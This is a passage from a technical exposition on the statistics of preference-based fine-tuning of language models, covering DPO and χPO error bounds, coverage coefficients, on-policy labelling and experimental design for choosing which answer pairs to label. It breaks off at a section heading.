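$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi_{\text{tar}}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Utilities lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, $V$ limits the implicit gaps, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, which must include the best policy for the combined objective.

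The best $\beta$ depends on the comparator's coverage, which developers do not know. If they choose $\beta$ without knowing the coverage, the bound contains $C^{\pi_{\text{tar}}}$ instead of its square root. $C^{\pi_{\text{tar}}}$ is also a density ratio, so for long answers the guarantee may be useless even if $C_r$ is small.

Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which χPO's loss falls like $1/\sqrt n$, while DPO's falls no faster than $1/\log n$ for any $\beta$. DPO overfits when $\beta$ is small and keeps the policy too close to the anchor when $\beta$ is large. Halving a loss of order $1/\sqrt n$ takes four times as many comparisons, but halving one of order $1/\log n$ requires squaring their number. DPO in this example amounts to fitting a bounded utility and then finding the best policy exactly, so its failure supports Song and colleagues' conjecture, at least for utility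 itself. Several papers from 2024 add a supervised term to DPO to make it pessimistic, but Huang and colleagues show that this fails on the same problem.

They compared the methods on TL;DR, with three runs per setting.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
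| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the standard setting for DPO, where the difference is smaller than the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. DPO does far worse with a weak penalty or long training. This is partly expected because χPO has an extra penalty at every value of $\beta$. The experiment shows that χPO is much less sensitive to poor settings, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

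### Faster rates for the regularised objective

When loss is measured in utility, guarantees usually require a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$. Recent papers prove that a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough when loss is measured with $J_\beta$ instead. The improvement comes from the curvature of the penalty. Suppose the best policy gives each of two answers half the time, and the fitted utility gap is wrong by a small amount $e$. The loss $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$ is then about $e^2/(8\beta)$. With $n$ labels, $e$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the loss shrinks like $1/n$.

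A small regularised loss does not imply nearly optimal utility. For any comparator,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{tar}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anc}}).$$

If the comparator always gives an answer that the anchor gives with probability 1/1,000, and $\beta=0.1$, the last term is 0.69. A regularised loss of 0.001 then guarantees only that the policy's utility is at most about 0.69 below the comparator's. To guarantee a utility loss of at most $\varepsilon$, developers would have to reduce $\beta$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The number of labels in the best of these bounds is proportional to $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$, so it would again grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$.

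#### With pessimism

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves the $1/\varepsilon$ rate assuming coverage of only one policy, the regularised optimum $\pi^*_\beta$. Its main theorems are for observed rewards, and it extends the analysis to comparison data using a coverage coefficient adapted to pairs. The learner subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the fitted utility and then applies the usual formula for the best anchored policy.

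The proof starts by bounding the loss by $1/\beta$ times the mean squared error in utility under some policy between $\pi^*_\beta$ and the learned one. Without pessimism, that intermediate policy is unknown, so the log has to cover every policy it could be. Pessimism makes every fitted utility too low. Moving from $\pi^*_\beta$ towards the learned policy then shifts probability away from the most underestimated answers, so the mean squared error is largest under $\pi^*_\beta$, and the log only needs to cover that policy.

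The number of samples required is of order $D^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors and the complexity of the utility class. Here $D^2$ is an average over the answers that $\pi^*_\beta$ gives. The value averaged for each answer is the largest ratio, over pairs of candidate utilities, of their squared disagreement on that answer to their mean squared disagreement on the logged data. Zhao and colleagues also prove that for small $\varepsilon$ some problems require a number of samples proportional to $C/(\beta\varepsilon)$, where $C$ is the largest density ratio of $\pi^*_\beta$ to the anchor. The two results do not match exactly, because neither coefficient always bounds the other.

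For a χ² penalty, they get a rate of $1/\varepsilon$ with no coverage condition and no pessimism. This works because the performance measure now includes the penalty, which is strong enough to keep both the learned policy and the best one close to the anchor. The result doesn't show that we can learn the utility of answers the log hardly contains. If we measure utility alone, the last term in the inequality above becomes $\beta$ times the χ²-divergence, or about $500\beta$ for the comparator with the 1/1,000 answer.

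#### Without pessimism

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that a learner can reach the $1/\varepsilon$ rate for the Kullback–Leibler objective without pessimism. The learner fits a utility by maximum likelihood and returns the best anchored policy for the fitted utility. They call this greedy sampling, although the penalty keeps the policy random.

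Their argument uses a bound on density ratios. If every candidate utility lies between 0 and 1, every policy the learner could return gives each answer between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its anchor probability. A log that covers the anchor therefore covers all these policies to some extent. The coefficient involves a pair of policies,

$$C(\pi^1,\pi^2) = \max_{x,a,b}\frac{\pi^1(a\mid x)\,\pi^2(b\mid x)}{\mu_0(a\mid x)\,\mu_1(b\mid x)},$$

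where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the distributions of the first and second logged answers. Under Bradley–Terry, the theorem requires

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{6\,e^{2/\beta+1}}{\beta}\cdot\frac{C(\pi_{\text{anc}},\pi_{\text{anc}})\,\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, where $N$ is the number of candidate utilities. If the anchor generated both answers, the coefficient is 1. Like the earlier density-ratio bound on $C_r$, it can be misleading if the two answers in a pair are dependent.

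Wu and colleagues call this single-policy coverage, but the exponential factor accounts for covering every other policy. The table omits constants and logarithms for the two results from Zhao and colleagues.

| Learner | Penalty in the objective | Coverage assumed | Labels needed at $\beta=0.1$, as a multiple of $\log N/\varepsilon$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic (Zhao and colleagues) | Kullback–Leibler | $\pi^*_\beta$ | $10\,D^2$ |
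| Greedy (Wu and colleagues) | Kullback–Leibler | two draws from the anchor | about $8\times10^{10}\,C$ |
| Greedy (Zhao and colleagues) | χ² | none | 10 |

The paper's simulations use $\beta=1$, where the factor for greedy sampling is only about 120. They have six actions and new labels in every round. In these simulations, greedy sampling did slightly worse than methods that seek out uncertain answers. The simulations do not test the guarantee for a fixed log or the small values of $\beta$ common in language-model training.

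Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for preferences without a utility, with a larger exponential factor. For the same kind of preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that covering a single policy cannot be enough to find an approximate Nash equilibrium. The results are compatible because Wu and colleagues include the anchor penalty when scoring policies, which keeps the equilibrium's probabilities within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the anchor's.

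### The shape of the training loss

DPO's logistic loss is one of several that developers use. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyse a family of losses that includes those of DPO and IPO. They measure success by the learned policy's divergence from a benchmark, the policy whose implicit gaps minimise the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO with Bradley–Terry labels, the benchmark is $\pi^*_\beta$.

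Their coverage condition compares errors under the benchmark with errors under the logged answers. Before squaring an error, they subtract its average over the logged answers to the same prompt, so the log again acts as a reference. Their bound depends on this coverage and gets worse the flatter the loss is around its minimum. The squared loss used by IPO has the same curvature everywhere, while the logistic loss used by DPO flattens at large gaps, the saturation described earlier. In a small summarisation experiment, IPO did better than DPO, as the bound suggests. Leaving the anchor's probabilities out of the loss made results slightly but consistently worse.

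The benchmark changes with the loss, however. With a win rate of $p$, the logistic loss leads to a gap of $\log[p/(1-p)]$ and the squared loss to $2p-1$. The theorem assumes that one policy can produce the right gap for every pair, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, squared-loss gaps generally do not add up this way. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each squared-loss gap is 0.46. The model then implies that A beats C 88% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.76 instead of 0.92. The theoretical case for the squared loss is therefore weaker when labels follow Bradley–Terry, although Agarwal and colleagues also give a version of the theorem for approximate fits.

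Agarwal and colleagues measure $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, while the loss in $J_\beta$ depends on the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$. In the three-answer counterexample, the first is 0.1 and the second is infinite. They assume bounded log-probabilities, which rules out infinite values but still allows the two divergences to differ greatly.

### How coverage improves over rounds of labelling

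If developers can collect new labels, they can improve coverage during training. In on-policy DPO, the current model generates pairs of answers, an annotator labels them, and DPO updates the model before the next round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why on-policy DPO can need far fewer labels than training on a fixed log.

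Suppose the anchor gives answer $a$ 1% of the time and $b$ 99%, while $\pi^*_\beta$ gives each half the time. With $\beta=0.25$, the utility of $a$ is then 1.15 higher than that of $b$. In a first batch of 5,000 pairs from the anchor, about 99 compare $a$ with $b$, and the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.24. The updated policy typically gives $a$ between 28% and 72% of the time, so at least 40% of the pairs in a second batch drawn from it compare the two answers. After 5,000 more labels, the standard error is about 0.05. If the second batch also came from the anchor, the standard error would be about 0.17.

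Kim and colleagues prove a general version for linear utility. They measure coverage by the smallest number $C$ for which the feature covariance within prompts under $\pi^*_\beta$ is at most $C$ times that under the sampling policy, in every direction. In the two-answer example, $C$ starts at $0.25/0.0099\approx25$. They take the largest value of $C$ over all policies whose weights lie within a given distance of the optimum's. Each round reduces that distance, which lowers the largest $C$ for the next round.

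On-policy DPO can need far fewer labels than a learner that only has pairs from the anchor. Let $R$ be the initial limit on the distance and $\varepsilon$ the target, both in units of utility divided by $\beta$. For some problems, any learner limited to the anchor's pairs needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels. On-policy DPO needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$. With $C=20{,}000$, $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these come to 2 million and about 92,000 labels, leaving out constants and factors for the number of features.

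These results concern distance from $\pi^*_\beta$, so they too do not account for utility lost because of the anchor penalty. They also require each batch, including the first, to be large compared with $C$. If the anchor almost never produces the good answers, the first batch will not contain enough of them to start the process. The model also learns whatever preferences the annotator has, which matters if the annotator is another AI model.

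Kim and colleagues show how to remove the dependence on $C$ by choosing some of the pairs deliberately. In each of two rounds, half the prompts and answers come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution. This distribution is computed before training to keep the largest uncertainty about any answer's features small. With $d$ features, the number of labels is then of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, however poorly the anchor covers the best policy.

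## Choosing which pairs to label

A developer who can pay for $N$ new labels can choose which pairs to label instead of using an existing log. This is a problem in *experimental design*, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to make. For linear utility, the difference covariance $\Sigma$ depends on the features of the pairs and not on which answers win. The developer can therefore calculate how well a set of pairs covers a policy before anyone labels them.

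Write $c_\pi = \phi(\pi) - \phi(\mu_{\text{ref}})$ for the feature difference between a policy and the reference, and let the design $D$ be the share of labels that each pair gets. If the answers in each pair are about equally good, the estimated lead of $\pi$ over the reference has variance

$$\frac{4}{N}\; c_\pi^\top \Sigma_D^{-1} c_\pi.$$

The quadratic form is the square of $C_{\text{lin}}$, and it is the only part that the choice of pairs affects.

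### One known comparator

A *c-optimal* design minimises $c^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}c$ for a single vector $c$. This is the relevant criterion when developers know which comparator they want to match, such as a new model that might replace the current one. The simplest approach is to label the comparator's answers directly against the reference's. The developers draw prompts from $\rho$, sample one answer from each policy, and ask people which is better. The average logged feature difference is then $c_\pi$ itself. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so for any direction $u$,

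$$(u\cdot c_\pi)^2 = \big(\mathbb E[u\cdot z]\big)^2 \le \mathbb E\big[(u\cdot z)^2\big] = u^\top\Sigma\,u.$$

So $C_{\text{lin}}$ is at most 1, however many features there are. The same step gives $C_r\le1$ for any class of utility functions, including neural networks. With a coefficient of 1, 400 labels on evenly matched answers give a standard error of 0.1.

Other pairs can be more informative than direct comparisons of the comparator with the reference if features link them to the comparator. Suppose utility is linear in length and the comparator's answers are 100 words longer than the reference's. A pair that differs by 200 words doubles the feature difference, so if the utility gap is still small, each label gives about four times as much information. But unlike direct comparisons, this relies on the second hundred words having the same effect as the first.

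### Several candidate comparators

Usually the developers don't know which policy is best, so they need a design that works for a set $\Pi$ of candidates. A *G-optimal* design minimises the worst case,

$$\min_D\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\; c_\pi^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}c_\pi.$$

Suppose one prompt has five answers with no shared features. R is the reference, and any of A, B, C and D might be best. We can treat the answers as points in an electrical network, with a wire between each labeled pair whose conductance is the number of labels on that pair. The effective resistance between two answers then equals $C_{\text{lin}}^2/N$. The table compares four ways to allocate the labels.

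| Labelled pairs | Resistance between R and another answer | Resistance between two other answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A–R only | $1/N$ for A, infinite for the rest | infinite |
| Star: R with each of the others | $4/N$ | $8/N$ |
| All ten pairs equally | $4/N$ | $4/N$ |
| Chain: R–A–B–C–D | $4/N$ to $16/N$ | $4/N$ to $12/N$ |

With 1,000 labels on evenly matched answers, resistances of $4/N$, $8/N$ and $16/N$ correspond to standard errors of 0.13, 0.18 and 0.25.

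Comparing all ten pairs measures differences from R as well as the star does, even though every label in the star includes R. With all ten pairs, each of the other four answers has $N/10$ direct comparisons with R and three two-step routes to R with conductance $N/20$ each, for a total of $N/4$, the same as in the star. For differences among those four answers, the star has only half the conductance that comparing all ten pairs gives.

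A mixture estimates differences from R better than either alone. If 68% of the labels go to the four pairs that include R and 32% to the other six, the resistance between R and each candidate falls to about $3.43/N$. This is the G-optimal design for matching any one of the four candidates. The resistance between two candidates is then about $5.24/N$.

A general limit explains why the all-pairs design can't be improved if every pair matters equally. Averaged over the labelled pairs, the squared coefficient is

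$$\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\big[z^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}z\big] = \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_D^{-1}\Sigma_D\big) = d,$$

where $d$ is the number of independent directions that the pairs span. The worst pair can't be better than the average, so its squared coefficient is at least $d$, which is 4 for five answers. A theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1960 implies that the best design always attains this limit.

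At this limit, developers who train a language model's last layer with 4,096 weights need about 1.6 million labels to get a standard error of 0.1 for every possible pair, compared with 400 for one known comparator. They can avoid most of this labeling by making a shortlist of candidate policies. If they divide direct comparisons with the reference equally among $K$ candidates, every candidate's squared coefficient is at most $K$, whatever the features are.

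### When utility gaps are large

These calculations treat every label as equally informative. Under Bradley–Terry, the information in a comparison is proportional to $\sigma'(\Delta)$, which is small when one answer is much better than the other. Suppose R is a weak model whose answer has utility 4 lower than each of the other four answers, which are equally good. The table gives the variance of each estimated gap.

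| Labelled pairs | Between R and another answer | Between two other answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Star | $226/N$ | $453/N$ |
| All ten pairs equally | $149/N$ | $20/N$ |

The star design uses all its labels on comparisons that R loses 98% of the time. With 1,000 labels, its estimate of the utility difference between two of the good answers has a standard error of 0.67, compared with 0.14 for the all-pairs design. A weak reference is therefore a poor choice for the answer that all others are compared against, even though the learner may still subtract its value.

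Even for a single comparator, comparing through an intermediate answer can be better, as in the earlier chain. If A is better than R by 4, $N$ direct comparisons estimate the gap with variance $57/N$. If B lies halfway between them, splitting the labels evenly between A–B and B–R reduces the variance to $38/N$. Direct comparison is better until the gap reaches about 3.3, where the better answer wins 96.5% of the time.

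Because of saturation, prompts with lopsided pairs need more labels. If the prompts share no features, the estimate of the comparator's overall lead has the lowest variance when prompt $x$ gets labels in proportion to $\rho(x)/\sqrt{\sigma'(\Delta_x)}$. With two equally common prompts whose gaps are 0 and 3, about 70% of the labels should go to the second. This is an example of Neyman allocation, a 1934 rule that *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) lists among the classical ways to minimise variance. The paper also derives labelling rules that do not assume the Bradley–Terry model, for use in ranking language models.

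The utility gaps are unknown before labelling. One solution is to label a small first batch, estimate the gaps, and use the estimates to choose the remaining pairs. Another is to ignore saturation and choose pairs based only on their features.

### Which pairs to compare for DPO

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, use a feature-based design for direct preference optimisation. They note that answers are much cheaper to generate than to label, so developers could generate many answers per prompt and label only the most informative pairs, instead of generating two and labelling that pair.

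#### The criterion

The researchers measure success with the anchored objective $J_\beta$. The loss in this objective is $\beta$ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for small errors is roughly a quadratic function of the error in the weights. The matrix of that quadratic function is, up to a constant, the policy's *Fisher information*. For a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in features, this is the average covariance of the features within a prompt,

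$$I(\theta) = \mathbb E_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}(\phi(x,a))\big].$$

With $n$ labels, the covariance of the error in the weights is roughly proportional to $\Sigma_D^{-1}/n$. Combining the two gives the criterion, which is to choose the design that minimises

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^\dagger\big) = \mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi^*_\beta}\Big[\big\|\phi(x,a)-\bar\phi(x)\big\|^2_{\Sigma_D^\dagger}\Big],$$

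where $\bar\phi(x)$ is the best policy's average feature vector for the prompt. The right-hand side, which holds in the linear case, is an average of squared coefficients, with the best policy itself as the reference. A G-optimal design protects against the worst candidate, whereas this one gives most weight to answers that the best policy would often give.

In the five-answer example, suppose the best policy gives each answer a fifth of the time. Without the factor for $\beta$, the criterion is 1.6 for all ten pairs, 2.56 for the star and 3.2 for the chain. If the best policy instead gave only A and B, each half the time, the criterion would be a quarter of the squared coefficient between A and B, so all the labels should go to that pair.

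The formula needs a restriction because the pseudo-inverse assigns zero uncertainty to unmeasured directions. With the uniform policy, labelling only A–R would score 0.1 and appear far better than any other design. Han and colleagues exclude such designs by assuming that the pairs cover every direction that comparisons could identify. Their implementation adds a small multiple of the identity, $\lambda I$, to $\Sigma_D$. With $\lambda=0.001$, the score for labelling only A–R rises to about 600.

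#### The guarantee

The main theorem shows that for large enough $n$, DPO's loss is at most a constant times $\operatorname{tr}(I\Sigma_D^\dagger)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its second part shows that every estimator's loss, averaged over a smooth prior distribution for the true weights, is at least another constant times the same quantity.

These bounds depend on the weights of the best policy, $\theta^*$, which are unknown. The researchers use the anchor's weights, $\theta_0$, instead, reasoning that the penalty keeps the best policy close to the anchor. They prove that the resulting design is within a constant factor of the best design, and that the factor depends on the distance between $\theta_0$ and $\theta^*$. The proof assumes that every design covers all the directions, which is false for a design with only one pair. Requiring each pair to receive a minimum share of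 the labels would fix this. With linear features, not knowing $\theta^*$ is not a problem, because $\Sigma_D$ is the same at $\theta_0$ and $\theta^*$.

#### The algorithm

The steps before labelling are as follows.

1. Generate several answers to each prompt with the fine-tuned model that will serve as the anchor.
2. Take the model's internal vector at the last token of each answer as $\phi(x,a)$.
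3. Fit a linear function of these features to the anchor's log-probabilities, turn it into a probability for each candidate answer, and compute the feature covariance $\hat I$ under those probabilities.
4. Find the shares $w_e$ of the pairs that minimise $\operatorname{tr}(\hat I A^{-1})$, where $A = \lambda I + \sum_e w_e\, g_e g_e^\top$ and $g_e$ is $\beta$ times the feature difference of pair $e$.
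5. Sample the pairs to label according to these shares.

For the fourth step, the researchers use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. At each iteration, it computes $g_e^\top A^{-1}\hat I A^{-1}g_e$ for every pair, the rate at which the criterion would fall if that pair had a larger share. It then moves some of the total share to the pair with the highest rate. A pair has a high rate if its feature difference lies in a direction that is poorly measured and matters for the policy. None of this uses labels, so developers can send all the pairs to labellers in one batch.

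#### The experiments

In simulations where the theory's assumptions hold, the design based on the anchor did nearly as well as one based on the true weights. Choosing pairs uniformly was less efficient. Choosing answers in proportion to the anchor's probabilities did worst, because most labels then went to a few common answers.

For a test with language models, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the utility. In one version, they generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and selected 175 of these pairs for DPO. In another, they generated eight answers to each of 175 prompts and selected one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt. The baselines used the first 175 prompts in the first version and the first two answers to each prompt in the second. Over 30 runs of the first version and 80 of the second, the designed datasets gave higher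 utility than the baselines at a given divergence from the anchor.

They also trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with features reduced to 128 dimensions. They selected 50% or 60% of the 160,800 existing pairs, and the baseline used the same number of pairs from the start of the dataset. GPT-4.1 compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the test data, on 500 prompts at each of three sampling temperatures. Models trained on the designed datasets had higher win rates than the baseline in every case.

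These results show that the design is better than an arbitrary choice, but the language-model experiments didn't compare it with simpler rules, such as choosing the pairs with the largest feature differences. The Anthropic dataset has only one pair per example, so that experiment tested which examples to keep rather than which answers to compare. If two methods each select half of the same pool, the resulting datasets probably share many pairs.

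Han and colleagues acknowledge that their theory's assumptions may hold only approximately for large neural policies. The number of labels needed before the upper bound applies grows with the number of parameters, which is 2.8 billion for the larger model. The guarantee is for $J_\beta$, so it doesn't count utility lost through the anchor penalty. The criterion includes saturation only in its constants, so it scores a pair with a gap of 4 the same as an even match with the same feature difference, although a label on the even match is 14 times as informative.

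#### Adding saturation and biased judges

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar criterion but multiplies each pair's contribution to the information matrix by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the win probability estimated from earlier feedback. Its theory gives the exact leading term of the loss as the number of labels grows, rather than a bound up to constants, but only for true weights close to the initial estimate.

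They also consider labels from a language-model judge whose preferences differ from people's. They write the judge's log-odds as $\theta\cdot z + a\cdot w$, where $w$ contains features that might bias the judge, such as the difference in length. If the more accurate answer is always the longer one, with $z=w=1$, the labels determine only the sum $\theta+a$. Reversing the length difference in half the pairs separates the two weights without losing information about $\theta$. The design therefore takes each pair's apparent information and subtracts the part that bias could explain equally well. On data from Chatbot Arena, with 17 judges and 15 label budgets, this design reduced an estimate of the policy's loss by 29.1% on average compared with one that ignored the overlap between $z$ and $w$.

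### Choosing pairs one at a time

A simple alternative to computing the whole design is to pick the next pair as the one with the most uncertain utility gap,

$$\max_z\; z^\top S^{-1}z, \qquad S = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top,$$

and then add it to the sum. With five answers and no shared features, this rule connects all five in its first four queries. After that it keeps choosing the pair with the highest resistance. Each query multiplies the determinant of $S$ by $1+z^\top S^{-1}z$. Since the determinant can't grow quickly forever if feature differences are bounded, the largest uncertainty must eventually fall.

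This rule doesn't use the labels either. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this in REGIME, an algorithm for tasks with several steps. It first learns how the environment responds to actions, then repeatedly picks the two policies whose difference in average features is most uncertain. Once it has a list of policy pairs, it runs both policies in each pair to produce two trajectories, and people label all the trajectory pairs together. The learner then fits a utility and maximises it without pessimism, because the labels cover the differences between all the policies. The number of labels needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$ grows like $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, with further factors for task length and saturation. The same trajectories can be used to learn several utility functions.

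Covering every difference wastes labels on policies that are clearly bad. An adaptive method can use earlier labels to rule these out. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) does this for a learner that has a log of unlabelled trajectories and no access to the environment. The method, Sim-OPRL, learns a model of the environment from the log and keeps every policy that would be best under some utility function consistent with the labels so far. From these, it picks the two policies for which plausible utility functions disagree most about the preferred trajectory. It simulates a trajectory from each and asks a person to compare them. The learner is optimistic about utility so that it explores, but pessimistic about the environment so that it avoids situations the log covers poorly.

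If people label only trajectories from the log, the bound in the paper includes a concentrability coefficient for utility. If they label simulated trajectories instead, this coefficient disappears, although the log must still cover how the environment responds to the best policy's actions. The table gives the average number of queries over six runs that each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale of 0 to 100.

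| Task | Most uncertain pair in the log | Sim-OPRL | Method with access to the environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star MDP, a small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| HalfCheetah, simulated running | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment simulation | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Pace and colleagues also varied the quality of the logged behaviour in the small test problem. Better behaviour generally reduced the number of queries, except when the log contained only optimal behaviour and so varied too little to learn from.

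Simulated trajectories are useful only if the learned environment model is good and people can judge them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, instead query only trajectories that are already in the log. They train several reward models on different resamples of the labels and a value function $V_i$ for each, and choose the pair that maximises

$$\Big|\big[V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big]-\big[V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big]\Big|.$$

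Suppose one value function gives two trajectories values of 5 and 3, and another gives them 9 and 7. The functions disagree by 4 about each trajectory but agree that the difference is 2, so a comparison would not help decide between the functions. If the second function gave 3 and 5 instead, they would disagree by 4 about the difference, and a label would help.

With ten queries per task, OPRIDE averaged about 67 across ten simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 57 for an earlier method based on information gain and 30 for one that chose pairs on which reward models disagreed. (The paper reports an average of 65.3, but its scores for the individual tasks average 67.3.) OPRIDE also reduces the weight of future rewards where the value functions disagree, so part of the improvement could come from that. An ablation kept this feature and changed only how the pairs were chosen. On a peg-insertion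 task, the score was 79.0 with OPRIDE's rule, 13.8 with random pairs and 9.7 with reward disagreement. On a reaching task, all three scores were between 83 and 88.

The paper's theorem covers a version that samples new trajectories from chosen policies, so it doesn't directly apply to the version in the experiments. Its bound includes the *Eluder dimension*, which measures how many surprising queries a class of functions allows. For linear utility, this is about the number of features. The bound for Sim-OPRL has no such factor, so it is a stronger guarantee.

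The methods differ in which pairs they assume someone can label.

| Method | Pairs available for labelling | Timing of labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace design for DPO | answers that the anchor generated for the same prompt | one batch |
| REGIME | any trajectories that the policies can produce in the environment | one batch |
| Sim-OPRL | trajectories simulated with a model learned from the log | repeated queries |
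| OPRIDE | trajectories already in the log | one query at a time |

### Checking an existing log

Developers who already have a log can use the same quantities to check whether it supports the policy they have in mind. They can start with the comparison graph. If each prompt has only one pair, any conclusion about unlogged answers depends entirely on features.

The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ show how well the log measures each direction in feature space. For evenly matched answers, the standard error along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is $2/\sqrt{n\lambda_j}$. With 10,000 comparisons and eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.0001, the standard errors are 0.02, 0.06 and 2. A small eigenvalue causes trouble only if the policy differs from the reference in that direction, since

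$$C_{\text{lin}}^2 = \sum_j \frac{(u_j\cdot c_\pi)^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $u_j$ is the direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$. If $c_\pi$ has components $(1,1,0)$, the squared coefficient is 11. Changing the last component to 0.1 raises it to 111. The number of pairs also limits the number of measured directions, so 1,000 pairs can't determine 4,096 weights.

Records of how the pairs were formed can reveal problems that don't appear in the counts. Developers should check whether the two answers were drawn independently, whether the same model always wrote the first answer, and whether someone selected the best and worst of several answers, because density-ratio bounds assume independent draws. They should also look for features, such as language, that never differ within a pair.

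The most direct check is to compute the coefficient $C_{\text{lin}}$ for the intended policy. The developers sample answers from that policy and from the reference on the same prompts, then average the feature differences to estimate $c_\pi$, which they use to calculate $C_{\text{lin}}$. For evenly matched pairs, $2C_{\text{lin}}/\sqrt n$ is the standard error of the policy's estimated lead over the reference. An estimated lead of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3 is poor evidence that the policy is better. If the developers had to add $\lambda I$ to invert $\Sigma$, they should repeat the calculation with a smaller $\lambda$. If the coefficient keeps growing as $\lambda$ shrinks, the policy differs from the reference in a direction the log doesn't measure.

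The same calculation shows which label to buy next. With $S=n\Sigma$, one more comparison with feature difference $z$ reduces $c_\pi^\top S^{-1}c_\pi$ by

$$\frac{(z^\top S^{-1}c_\pi)^2}{1+z^\top S^{-1}z}.$$

In the earlier log, with 1,000 comparisons of A with B and 10 of B with C, the resistance between A and C is 0.101. One more A–B label lowers it by 0.000001, one more B–C label by 0.0091, and one A–C label by 0.0093.

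### Features that change during training

All the calculations with $\Sigma$ assume fixed features, but developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features. If two answers have nearly identical vectors at the start, a design based on those vectors gives the pair almost no labels. Training may later separate the vectors, and the log then has little information about a difference that affects the policy. A log can therefore pass the coefficient check with the initial features and fail it with the final ones.

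Han and colleagues' theory allows for changing features by defining $g_e$ as the gradient of the implicit utility gap with respect to all the parameters. But their guarantee for designs based on the anchor weakens as the trained weights move away from it. The full matrix would also be far too large to compute for a network with billions of parameters, so they use last-token vectors instead. Their IMDb results are some evidence that initial features are still useful, because the designed datasets did better even when they trained all of GPT-2-large's parameters.

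One way to deal with the problem is to label in batches and recompute the features after each batch. OPRIDE recomputes them after every query by retraining its reward and value models. That is practical for ten queries on simulated robots, but for a large language model each round requires a training run and a wait for labellers.

Developers can also choose some of the pairs uniformly at random from the pool. If a share $\alpha$ of the labels goes to such pairs, $\Sigma_D$ is at least $\alpha$ times the uniform design's covariance in every direction, whatever features the network learns. The coefficient for any policy is therefore at most $1/\sqrt\alpha$ times its value under uniform sampling. If a quarter of the labels go to random pairs, a design based on the wrong features at most doubles the standard error of uniform sampling. Developers who already know which policy they want to match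 can avoid the problem by comparing its answers directly with the reference's, because the bound of 1 on that policy's coefficient holds for any features.

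## What experiments on language-model data show

If coverage of differences explains which preference datasets work, a dataset should help most when its pairs measure how better answers differ from those the model already gives. The experimental evidence is indirect. Researchers have varied which model wrote the answers, how good the answers were and how far apart they were, then compared benchmark scores. These properties probably all affect coverage, but the studies do not report a coefficient such as $C_{\text{lin}}$. They also trained models of at most 11 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

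### Where the answers come from

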